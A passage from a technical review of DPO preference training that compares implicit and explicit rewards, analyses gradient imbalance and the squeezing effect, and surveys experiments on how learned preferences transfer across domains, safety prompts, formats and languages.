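| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

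The implicit reward was again worse on reworded answers, and this time it was also worse in domain. On mathematics and code, however, the implicit reward trained on UltraFeedback was ten points better than the explicit model. Razin and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward is weaker because it depends on specific words, and that a new domain alone does not put it at a disadvantage.

That account could explain part of the earlier result, because most of Lin and colleagues' tests went from one chat dataset to another, where the subjects overlap and much of the difference lies in who wrote the answers. It doesn't explain why their Gemma-2B models, also trained on UltraFeedback, scored 82.95% with the explicit reward and 71.74% with the implicit one on RewardBench's reasoning section, which consists of mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues used the same material, plus a second mathematics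 set and different models, and found the opposite order. The last row of the table is harder to dispute, since both kinds of reward, after training on mathematics, ranked answers to chat and coding prompts barely better than chance.

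## How answers the model would rarely write distort training

The starting model may give off-policy answers a very low probability. Training on them can then harm the model even when the prompts exactly match the target use.

An unfamiliar prompt does not by itself make the answers improbable, because a team can sample answers to any prompt from the model being trained, as Sun and colleagues did with UltraFeedback's prompts. Conversely, a model trained on thousands of cooking questions may still assign a low probability to a professional chef's clipped reply.

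Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, measured how improbable such answers can be, using problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics. Baichuan2-33B, a Chinese-English model, gave the tokens of its own answers an average log-probability of −0.36, or a probability of 0.70 per token. For the worked solutions that come with MATH, the average was −1.28, or 0.28 per token. Over 300 tokens, the totals would be −108 and −385 nats. The problems came from the same set, so most of the difference must come from who wrote the answers. Yan and colleagues did not vary how familiar the problems were, so their figures don't show how often unfamiliar prompts and improbable answers occur together.

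### The gradient on each answer

For one pair, the DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. Write $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ for the probabilities that the model in training gives the chosen and rejected answers. Yan and colleagues differentiate the loss with respect to each, and their result simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_w}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_l} = +\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_l}$$

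The two expressions differ only in sign and denominator. The gradient on the rejected answer's probability is therefore larger by a factor of $\pi_w/\pi_l$, which grows as training separates the two answers. When $\beta$ is below 1 and $\pi_l$ approaches zero, the gradient on $\pi_l$ grows without limit while the gradient on $\pi_w$ vanishes.

Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops making the chosen answer more likely and instead makes the rejected one less likely. The two answers often share words, so the chosen answer's probability tends to fall as well, and the probability both lose goes to answers outside the dataset. Off-policy data should make this worse, because the rejected answer's probability starts close to zero.

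It is easy to read too much into the ratio, though. Multiplying each gradient above by the probability of its answer converts it to a gradient on the log-probability and cancels the denominators. This leaves the push from DPO's update formula, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, which is equally strong on both answers. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues similarly find that the gradients on individual tokens are of the same scale, and they argue that the damage arises in the probability of whole sequences.

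They also argue that reward models avoid the problem because a reward model's gradients on its two scores are equal and opposite. This compares a reward model's scores with DPO's probabilities, but DPO's gradients on its two implicit rewards are also equal and opposite.

If every answer were a single token with its own adjustable logit, the raw score from which the model computes a probability, DPO would always make the chosen answer more probable. Each step would raise the chosen token's logit, lower the rejected token's by the same amount and leave the others unchanged. The chosen answer can become less probable only if answers share parameters, as they do in any real language model.

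### A falling loss and a less likely answer

With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair's chosen answer might start with a log-probability of −40 nats and its rejected answer with −45. After some training, these might fall to −42 and −60.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen answer | −40 | −42 |
| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −45 | −60 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.1 × (−2 + 15) = 1.3 |
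| Loss | 0.693 | 0.241 |
| Ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ | 148 | 66 million |
| Push on each log-probability, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ | 0.050 | 0.021 |

The loss has dropped by almost two thirds, yet the chosen answer is only about a seventh as probable as it was. The last two rows describe the same state of training. The imbalance measured on probabilities has become enormous, while the push on each log-probability has fallen by more than half.

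An answer with a log-probability of −40 nats has a probability of about $4\times10^{-18}$, so reducing it to zero would free almost no probability for other answers. A user notices a change only if the same updates also change the probabilities of many other answers, through the words and internal representations they share with the recorded ones.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured this pattern while training Pythia-410M, a small open model, on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 11.90 nats on average and that of the rejected ones by 26.35, so the gap between them widened by 14.45. Answers unrelated to the prompt fell by 27.55. This last drop is harmless in itself, since nobody wants a reply to some other question, but it shows how far the updates spread beyond the recorded pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that chosen and rejected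 answers also became much less likely after DPO on test pairs.

### Simulations with a few answers

To watch the whole process, Yan and colleagues built a toy model with four prompts and ten possible answers. Each prompt has its own best answer, four other answers serve as rejected ones, and the remaining two never appear in the preference data. A small neural network stands in for the language model. It initially gives each of the eight answers in that data a probability of 0.12, to imitate on-policy data.

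Early in training, the chosen answers gained probability and the rejected ones lost it, as intended. Later the chosen answers also began to lose probability, while the two unseen answers gained it. To imitate off-policy data, Yan and colleagues then lowered the starting probability of the chosen answers, the rejected answers or both to 0.02. Probability shifted least towards the unseen answers when both kinds started at 0.12, and in that case the chosen answer peaked at about 0.6.

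The simulation made up to 2,000 passes over the same few pairs, whereas a typical DPO run makes one pass over its data. Yan and colleagues say that the toy model exaggerates the effect to make it visible. They defend the repetition by arguing that individual tokens, unlike whole answers, recur many times in a real dataset.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) derive the same gradient ratio in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* and study it with 100 answers arranged along a line. The model's probabilities and the answers' true values form bell curves centred on different points. When pairs are drawn evenly from the whole line, DPO's strongest upward push can land beyond the best answers, on ones that the model rarely writes and people do not especially value. When pairs come from the model's own distribution, this bias largely disappears and DPO behaves much like a method with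 balanced gradients.

The overshoot occurs because, in their analysis, the push on an answer depends on how often it wins comparisons minus how often the model's current probabilities imply it should. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a similar rule for a single training step. A mediocre answer to which the model assigns almost no probability wins far more often than predicted, so it gets a large push upwards. By the same rule, a good answer loses probability if the model's probabilities imply that it should win more often than it does.

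Ma and colleagues assume that changing one answer's logit has almost no effect on any other answer's. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but it leaves out the parameters that answers share in a real model. Because of these shared parameters, training can make chosen answers less likely, and it also affects how the model answers new prompts.

### Four sets of answers to the same maths problems

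Yan and colleagues also tested the idea on Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B. For the on-policy pairs, the 33B model wrote eight answers to each MATH training problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst, using the official solution as a guide. The researchers dropped problems whose eight answers were all good or all bad, which left 5,826 pairs. The off-policy pairs used the official solution as the chosen answer and, as the rejected one, an answer from Qwen, an older and weaker 7-billion-parameter model. Two more sets mixed these sources. All four sets use MATH training problems, so the experiment separates the effect of the answers from that of the prompts.

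GPT-4 then marked each model's solutions from 1 to 5, with 5 for a correct answer reached by correct working. Before DPO, 32.2% of the 13B model's solutions earned a 5. On-policy pairs raised this to 37.1%, and off-policy pairs lowered it to 26.8%. The 33B model began at 44.5% and improved to 47.5% with on-policy pairs and 46.6% with off-policy pairs.

These averages combine 2,000 test problems from MATH with 1,072 from SuperCLUE-Math. Yan and colleagues included SuperCLUE-Math, which is part of a Chinese benchmark, as an out-of-distribution test. The published 13B and 33B averages give the two tests opposite weights, so they are not comparable. The separate results, again as percentages of solutions marked 5, are more informative.

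| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Official solutions | Baichuan2-33B | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Official solutions | Qwen | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

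The 33B model improved on MATH with all four sets of answers, but both mixed sets lowered its SuperCLUE score, by 7.3 and 4.7 points. A team that tested only on problems like those in its training data would have seen four successful runs. Averaging the two tests also hides the loss. With the model's own chosen answers and Qwen's rejected ones, its combined score stayed at 44.5% because the gain on MATH offset the loss on SuperCLUE.

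Improbable answers explain only part of the results in the table. On SuperCLUE, the 33B model did as well after training on the fully off-policy set as after training on the on-policy set. If improbable answers were the main cause of harm, the fully off-policy set should have given that model its worst results.

The recorded probabilities fit the theory even less well. In the 13B model's best run, the chosen answers became less likely, with their average log-probability per token falling from −0.918 to −0.968. In its worst run they became more likely, rising from −1.747 to −1.662, so a fall in the chosen answers' probability is a poor sign of harm. Yan and colleagues put more weight on how fast the rejected answers' probability falls, and this fall was indeed slowest in the best run, at 0.06 per token. But it was fastest, at 0.31, in a run that used official solutions as chosen answers and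 the 33B model's own solutions as rejected ones, and that run left the 13B model's average slightly higher than before DPO.

The term "on-policy" does not strictly fit the 13B model's training data. The model wrote too few good answers to serve as chosen ones, so Yan and colleagues trained it on the 33B model's answers, reasoning that both models had learned from the same data. The 13B model gave those answers an average log-probability of −0.92 per token, roughly midway between the 33B model's own figure and the 13B model's figure for the official solutions. Its gain may partly reflect learning from a stronger model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues on theoretical grounds that DPO receives no direct signal to raise the probability of good answers that are missing from the pairs. A weak model's own answers may be probable, but none of them may be good enough to learn from.

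### The squeezing effect

If the recorded answers all become less likely, some other answers must become more likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, argue that most of the lost probability goes to whatever the model was already most likely to write. They call this the squeezing effect.

This follows from how a model turns logits into probabilities. A step that lowers the log-probability of one token also raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. The invented example below shows one large step of this kind with four possible tokens, of which D is rejected.

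| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.010 |
| After | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

D's probability could fall by at most 0.01, so nearly all of A's gain came from B and C. Nobody had rejected either of them, and one might have been the better answer. Ren and Sutherland show that the squeeze is generally worse when the rejected token is less probable and when the distribution is more sharply peaked. Pretrained models usually have sharply peaked distributions, and off-policy answers are often improbable.

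A full DPO step also pushes up the probability of the chosen answer. Where both answers have the same text so far, this push exactly cancels the changes to A, B and C, except that whichever token is chosen still rises. Squeezing can therefore occur only after the two answers diverge in wording. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the combined effect is more complicated than their single-step analysis describes.

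Experiments on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters tracked how DPO changed the probability of different texts. The models were trained on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 prompts, the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both and several unrelated texts all lost probability. Only the sequence made up of the model's most likely token at every position gained, and its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Such a sequence need not be a good answer, and a model that concentrates on its most likely tokens may begin to repeat itself.

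If improbable rejected answers cause the squeeze, making them more probable beforehand should weaken it. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to an ordinary model's in 47% of comparisons before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude as the judge, the latter figure was 60%. Mouiche and Bahi tried the same preparation on Pythia-410M. Unrelated answers fell by 20.27 nats instead of 27.55, but the chosen answers still fell by 12.20, slightly more than without the preparation.

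Their test adds a "gate" to the training step. It weakens the downward push on a rejected answer once the model gives that answer a low probability, and otherwise leaves DPO nearly unchanged. With the gate, chosen answers gained 1.2 to 1.3 nats instead of losing 11.9, and unrelated answers lost less than 4. The gap between chosen and rejected answers still widened, by 8.5 to 8.9 nats. This is good evidence that continuing to push down improbable answers causes much of the collapse in that model. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion for models that also take images, tracing the squeeze to rejected answers that the model can already easily tell apart from chosen ones.

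### When the two answers are too similar

Chosen answers also lose probability when they were likely to begin with. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines *likelihood displacement* as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the loss improves. The paper calls this benign if equally good answers gain probability instead, and catastrophic if much worse ones do.

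The smallest experiments each trained a model on one prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement, and used one-word answers. A short round of SFT had already made the chosen word likely. Training OLMo-1B to favour "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, on average across ten prompts, and made other words more likely, including "Yes". In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell less, from 0.65 to 0.44, and "Yes" again became more likely.

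This can happen as it does in Song and colleagues' example of extrapolation, but with a bad result. If the model represents "No" as lying between "Never" and "Yes", training it to favour "No" over "Never" moves it towards "Yes", which gains the most probability.

For longer answers, Razin, Malladi and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score. Add up the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen answer to get $H_w$, and do the same for the rejected answer to get $H_l$. The score is

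$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. UltraFeedback's pairs were sorted by this score and used for training in groups of 512. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses.

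In one safety experiment, training on pairs of similar answers made two models refuse unsafe prompts less often. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as better. For more than 70% of prompts both answers were refusals, so the pairs mostly taught the models to favour one refusal over another. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on those prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%.

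These answers were on-policy. When the same models trained on answers that various other models had written and people had labelled, the chosen answers became more likely and refusal rates did not fall. Yan and colleagues found the opposite with the 13B model. The two results are compatible if the contrast between the answers in a pair matters as well as their probability. Yan and colleagues paired the best of eight answers with the worst and discarded problems without a clear difference, while Razin, Malladi and colleagues kept pairs of near-identical refusals. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores also prevented the fall in refusal rates.

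### The role of rejected answers over a whole run

Most of this theory describes a single update. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue against extending the squeezing account from one update to an entire DPO run, because the push on chosen answers keeps changing the model's state.

Researchers trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback and recorded each finished model's replies to held-out prompts. At each saved checkpoint, they then split the DPO gradient into the part that raises the probability of chosen answers and the part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. They calculated which part moved the model towards the replies it eventually gave.

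On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, raising the probability of chosen answers accounted for nearly all of the model's movement towards its eventual replies. The pattern was different on prompts from HH-RLHF, a separate collection of similar requests. Early in training, raising chosen answers moved the model towards its eventual replies, while lowering rejected answers moved it away. Later, these effects reversed. Lowering rejected answers therefore affected replies to out-of-domain prompts more than replies to prompts like the training data.

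This influence is not necessarily harmful, because the calculation shows what moved the model towards its final replies, whether they were good or bad. Win rates fell when Wang and colleagues removed the push on rejected answers early in training, and also when they removed the push on chosen answers later. If the early push on rejected answers only shifted probability to bad replies, removing it should have raised win rates.

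## What happens when preferences learned in one domain are tested in another

Rafailov and colleagues ran a small test of domain transfer when they introduced DPO in 2023. They trained GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on comparisons of Reddit summaries, then had it summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-4 compared each summary with the human-written one. The DPO model won 36% of these comparisons, and a PPO model with the same starting point won 26%. On Reddit posts, the two models had won about 61% and 57%, so DPO's lead was larger on news. With slightly more random sampling, the news figures were 31% and 23%.

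PPO had also trained on unlabelled posts, but those came from Reddit too, so the test provides little evidence about what PPO could gain from unlabelled news articles. There is also no news score for GPT-J before preference training, so we can't tell whether either method improved the news summaries or made them worse. The drop from 61% to 36% is only the difference between the Reddit and news scores, and part of it may arise because the human summaries of news articles are harder to beat than those that Reddit users wrote.

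Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made the missing comparison between PPO and SFT. They trained LLaMA-7B on the same Reddit data and tested it on the same news articles, after SFT and again after PPO. PPO generalised better than SFT, especially when the test prompts differed more from the training prompts. It also made the model's answers to any one prompt much more alike. Kirk and colleagues did not test DPO, but later studies adopted their design.

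### Two models and three pairs of domains

Karouzos and colleagues applied that design to DPO in 2026, using two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They used the two domain pairs described earlier, Reddit to news and engineering to cooking, and built a third from PKU-SafeRLHF, with source prompts about cybercrime and target prompts about violence and physical harm.

They compared DPO with PPO and three other ways to train on preferences. GRPO, another form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. KTO learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. ORPO combines the ordinary SFT loss with a penalty on rejected answers and uses no reference model.

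Before preference training, each model had SFT on source data, target data or a mixture of the two, or skipped SFT entirely. The preference pairs came only from the source domain, with 92,000 pairs for Reddit. DPO ran for one pass over the data (four in the safety test) with $\beta$ at 0.1. All runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed. For summaries and questions, GPT-5-nano chose between the model's answer and a human-written one, and the win rate excludes ties.

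### Reddit preferences and news summaries

As the first section showed, DPO on Reddit preference pairs raised the news win rate of the Llama model trained only on Reddit data by 22 points. The same pairs had very different effects on models with other training histories. The table gives the win rates before and after DPO.

| SFT before DPO | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news |
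|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 → 85.17 | 15.96 → 38.29 | 41.78 → 41.10 | 39.14 → 40.10 |
| Reddit | 59.57 → 89.87 | 36.07 → 58.09 | 43.09 → 40.74 | 39.04 → 41.70 |
| Reddit and news | 61.56 → 87.72 | 57.31 → 68.50 | 41.50 → 87.78 | 40.40 → 66.90 |
| News | 66.20 → 67.83 | 54.90 → 56.82 | 39.58 → 91.00 | 38.24 → 60.40 |

None of the eight runs lowered a news score. In five of them, DPO raised the win rate on Reddit posts above 85% and the news score by between 11 and 27 points. In the other three, it hardly changed either score. So on this task, models that stayed poor at news had usually failed to learn from the Reddit pairs.

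It is much less clear why some runs failed to learn. OLMo made no progress from Reddit pairs until its SFT included news articles. Llama, by contrast, learned almost nothing from those pairs when its SFT had covered only news. When Karouzos and colleagues gave that Llama model a round of SFT on Reddit before DPO, it reached 91.88 on Reddit and 65.56 on news. They suggest that the extra round prepares the model for the task DPO will train it on. That may be right for Llama, but it can't explain OLMo, whose highest Reddit score came without any SFT on Reddit. DPO's learning rate may matter here, and an early version of the paper gives it as $10^{-6}$ while a later one gives $10^{-5}$.

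The source-target difference is a poor measure of how well preferences transfer. OLMo with Reddit SFT learned nothing from DPO, yet its difference of −0.96 suggests perfect transfer. For OLMo with news SFT, DPO improved news summaries by 22 points, but the difference of 30.60 suggests severe over-specialisation.

The same problem affects the comparison between DPO and reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO and the other offline methods perform best in their training domain and fail to transfer, while PPO generalises well and GRPO avoids over-specialising. They base this conclusion on the following scores for Llama after SFT on Reddit.

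| | Reddit | News | Source-target difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 |
| GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |

The three preference methods score within two points of one another on news. Their source-target differences vary so much because of their Reddit scores, as training with PPO on Reddit made the model worse at that task. These results give no reason to prefer one of the three for news alone, but they favour DPO if Reddit performance also matters. KTO and ORPO transferred less well, scoring at most 51.10 and 47.60 respectively on news when trained on Reddit data alone.

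Lin and colleagues found that, after training on Reddit, an explicit reward model ranks news summaries more accurately than DPO's implicit reward does, which suggests that PPO should do better. PPO led by 1.6 points in this experiment, but DPO led by ten points in the 2023 test. The two studies used different models, judges and PPO settings, and PPO is very sensitive to its settings, so they don't establish that either algorithm transfers better.

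### Engineering preferences and cooking questions

The question-answering test gives a different picture. Here are the win rates before and after DPO on pairs from the engineers' forum.

| SFT before DPO | Llama, engineering | Llama, cooking | OLMo, engineering | OLMo, cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.59 → 64.01 | 61.37 → 61.96 | 60.67 → 60.02 | 57.34 → 56.69 |
| Engineering | 60.74 → 60.73 | 60.08 → 61.45 | 61.30 → 60.25 | 64.35 → 57.53 |
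| Both | 59.14 → 59.40 | 60.68 → 58.80 | 62.33 → 59.07 | 66.16 → 57.40 |
| Cooking | 63.81 → 59.29 | 64.94 → 64.69 | 61.72 → 60.21 | 66.68 → 58.15 |

Llama's cooking scores hardly change. The 1.88-point fall in the earlier example was for the model whose SFT covered both forums. After SFT on engineering alone, the score rose by 1.37 points.

After training on engineering preference pairs, OLMo lost 6.8 to 8.8 points on cooking in all three runs that began with SFT. This is the clearest degradation in the two tasks, and Llama had no comparable loss after training on the same pairs. The domain gap seems an obvious cause, since OLMo lost only 1.0 to 3.3 points on engineering questions.

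But the pretrained OLMo's scores, in the top row, suggest another explanation. SFT on engineering answers raised its cooking score by 7.0 points, and DPO then lowered it by 6.8. On engineering questions, SFT added 0.6 points and DPO removed 1.1. The other two SFT mixtures show the same pattern, and after DPO every OLMo model scores within a point of the pretrained model on cooking. DPO appears to have undone the gains from SFT. OLMo lost more on cooking because it had gained more there, and the distance between engineering and cooking may have had little to do with the loss.

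After SFT on engineering, the KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO versions of OLMo also scored below 59 on cooking, down from 64.35, so the DPO loss alone is not responsible for the drop. The methods differed more when SFT had covered only cooking. PPO kept a score of 65.53 and GRPO 63.50, while DPO fell to 58.15.

Karouzos and colleagues describe helpfulness in answering questions as largely unaffected by domain shift, because the differences between source and target domains stay close to zero, even where OLMo's cooking score fell.

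The scores come from GPT-5-nano, whose judgements agree only loosely with human ones. Karouzos and colleagues showed 60 pairs of answers from each forum to three volunteers per forum. On cooking, each volunteer agreed with GPT-5-nano on between 62% and 80% of the pairs, excluding ties, and volunteers agreed with one another on 77%. Much of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.22 and 0.48. The volunteers also did not need to know anything about cooking. Differences of one or two points therefore mean very little, though a fall of seven to nine points in three separate runs is harder to dismiss.

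The judge's scores miss some changes in the answers to cooking questions. For example, one user asks why recipes put chopped celery, carrots and onions under a roasting turkey. The pretrained Llama answers that they flavour the gravy. After SFT and DPO on the engineers' forum, it gives a long answer about juices running off the pan, smoke, flare-ups and the risk of an oven fire. The model whose SFT covered both forums gives an answer about stock and gravy again. GPT-5-nano often rated the engineering style as helpful, so the researchers also tried the stricter judge described earlier.

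The human answer to the turkey question isn't a useful standard because it recommends putting potatoes under the bird but never says what the vegetables are for. A pretrained model can win 60% of the time against answers like this, and a higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean that a cook would prefer the model's answer.

### Pairs made by a larger model

If a team has target prompts but no preference labels for them, it can have a stronger model write the chosen answers. Karouzos and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as this teacher. It wrote three answers to each target prompt, and they paired each one, as the chosen answer, with the dataset's existing answer as the rejected one. They then trained the smaller model with SFT on the teacher's answers and DPO on the pairs.

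| | Llama, news | OLMo, news | Llama, cooking | OLMo, cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best DPO model with source pairs | 68.50 | 66.90 | 64.69 | 58.15 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 83.37 | 70.54 | 76.04 | 66.74 |
| The same SFT, then DPO on pseudo-labels | 78.50 | 72.26 | 75.52 | 65.27 |

Pseudo-labelling produced the highest target scores of any DPO setting in all four columns, but almost all of the gain came before DPO began. The DPO stage lowered the score in three of the four columns, so these results support imitating a good teacher on target prompts but offer little support for preference training. For OLMo on cooking, the teacher's answers were no better than the human ones, since SFT on the human answers had already brought it to 66.68.

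The test also closely resembles the training. In a check of 200 pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's answer to the existing one 96.5% of the time for news and 97.5% for cooking. The win rate measures how often the same judge prefers the trained model's answer to a human-written one, so a model that has simply learned to write like the teacher will score well in any domain. After training on pseudo-labelled news articles, Llama scored 95.79 on Reddit posts, higher than any model trained on Reddit preferences.

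A control separates the teacher's contribution to the gain from that of the target prompts. Llama scored 58.09 on news when trained on human preferences from Reddit, 62.88 when trained on teacher-made data for the source domain, and 78.50 when trained on teacher-made data for the target domain. By this estimate, the teacher's quality added about five points and the relevant prompts about sixteen. This strongly supports using prompts that match the target, though the control covers only one task and one model.

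With only a tenth of the target prompts, which came from a news collection of 287,000 articles, Llama scored 77.08 after DPO and 83.68 after SFT alone, almost the same as with the full set. The model seems to learn a way of writing summaries from the teacher, which doesn't take hundreds of thousands of examples.

That way of writing is very uniform. To measure variety, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 articles and computed one minus the average similarity in meaning between them. Llama scored 0.46 after SFT on Reddit, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit pairs and 0.07 after pseudo-labelling. SFT on the teacher's answers alone also gave 0.07, so the teacher's answers caused this loss of variety and DPO did not add to it. The pseudo-labelled models kept more variety with PPO and GRPO, scoring 0.22 and 0.25.

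Sixteen similar summaries of one article need not be a fault, since a summary should stick to its article. Summaries of different articles also became similar, which is more worrying. Those of pieces about food trends, tourism on the Greek islands and the rules of football all followed the same template, stating what the article discusses, then what its author argues or advises, then a further recommendation. The diversity score only compares summaries of the same article, so it would not have detected this.

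The worst result was on safety, where OLMo's score fell from 95.64 to 63.14 under DPO. One possible explanation is the way the pairs are made. Every non-empty answer from the teacher becomes a chosen answer, without a check that it is safer than the answer it replaces. The instructions also ask the teacher to be informative and to avoid a bare refusal. Where the dataset's own answer was a plain refusal, DPO would push the model away from refusing, much as it did in the previous section's experiment with pairs of near-identical refusals. Nobody has tested this explanation on OLMo.

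### Refusals, facts and length on new prompts

Other studies found that safety training with DPO carries over very well to new prompts, at least in some models. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) took a LLaMA-7B model that had gone through SFT on ordinary instructions and trained it on preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF and from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. They tested safety with harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF and two other collections, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew an unsafe answer, as judged by Llama-3.1-70B.

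| | PKU-SafeRLHF (source) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, before preference training | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| LLaMA-7B, DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| LLaMA-7B, PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| LLaMA-7B, KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2, before preference training | 17.4 | | 83.4 |
| Qwen2, DPO | 7.3 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2, KTO | 1.7 | 16.9 | 15.8 |

The fall from 91.3% to 2.4% on DataAdvisor is among the largest out-of-domain gains from DPO in the literature. The model wrongly refused at most 2.7% of harmless requests, so it did not achieve this gain by refusing everything. Part of the gain arose because the model's SFT had contained no safety data. DPO was teaching it to refuse for the first time, and almost any such training would help on almost any set of harmful requests.

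DPO did much less for Qwen2, which still gave unsafe answers to 42% of the requests in each new collection. KTO transferred worse than DPO on LLaMA-7B but much better on Qwen2. (The empty cell replaces a published figure of 0.4%, which doesn't fit the large drop in safety on BeaverTails that Janiak and colleagues report for the same model.) Which method generalises better can therefore depend on the model.

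On harmless prompts, DPO made LLaMA-7B slightly more accurate but much wordier. The share of its answers that were at least as accurate as the reference answers rose from 62.0% to 63.4% on AlpacaEval and from 75.8% to 82.7% on a set of harder, multi-step instructions. The share that were at least as concise as the reference answers fell from 53.4% to 31.7% on AlpacaEval and from 56.5% to 31.1% on the multi-step instructions. People agreed with the judge about conciseness only 63% of the time, so the exact size of these drops is uncertain.

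Conciseness also fell on AlpacaFarm's own test prompts, from 66.3% to 49.0%, so a domain gap doesn't explain the wordiness. The preference data favoured longer answers, and the model applied that preference to other instructions, but not to Reddit summaries, where conciseness stayed at 54%. Janiak and colleagues suggest that long answers also help with safety, because they leave room to offer a harmless alternative after a refusal. If so, the same habit would count as good transfer on a safety test and as degradation on a conciseness test.

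### Answer formats

Preference training is sometimes meant to teach a format that applies to any subject. *METIS-SPECS* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to prepare Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images as well as text, for reinforcement learning. Both answers in each of the 9,000 preference pairs were correct, but the chosen one put its reasoning and final answer in separate marked parts, and the rejected one broke that format.

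Chen and colleagues call a test out of distribution when it requires a different format from the one in training, so their result concerns instructions about form rather than new topics. Models trained with SFT on the chosen answers learned the training format faster than those trained with DPO, but did worse on prompts that required another format. DPO with an added SFT loss did best overall. They summarise performance with a "generalisation factor", a weighted harmonic mean of a model's gain on the training format and its gain on other formats, with more weight on the latter. Because the factor uses gains over the starting model, a model that has learned nothing can't score well, whereas the source-target difference can make such a model look as if it transfers well.

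The model that began with DPO and the added SFT loss kept its advantage after both models went through identical reinforcement learning. It averaged 50.02 on five tests of reasoning about images, compared with 47.65 for the model that began with SFT and 43.31 for the original model.

The source of the chosen answers mattered as much as the training method. The best pairs came from a version of the same model after a short round of reinforcement learning, and training on them raised the average to 47.27 before the final stage. When the chosen answers came from a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, the average fell to 42.89, below the starting point, and the score on MEGA-Bench, the broadest of the five tests, dropped from 35.07 to 27.04. This degradation came from the off-policy answers rather than the prompts.

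### From English to other languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found that preferences learned through DPO in one language can transfer to others, even though a change of language alters almost every word of the prompt and the answer. They trained six models on 24,576 English pairs, in which the chosen continuation of a text was harmless and the rejected one toxic. They then gave the models text openings that tend to provoke abuse, in 17 languages, sampled 25 short continuations of each, and counted how often at least one was toxic.

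| | Before DPO | After DPO in English |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

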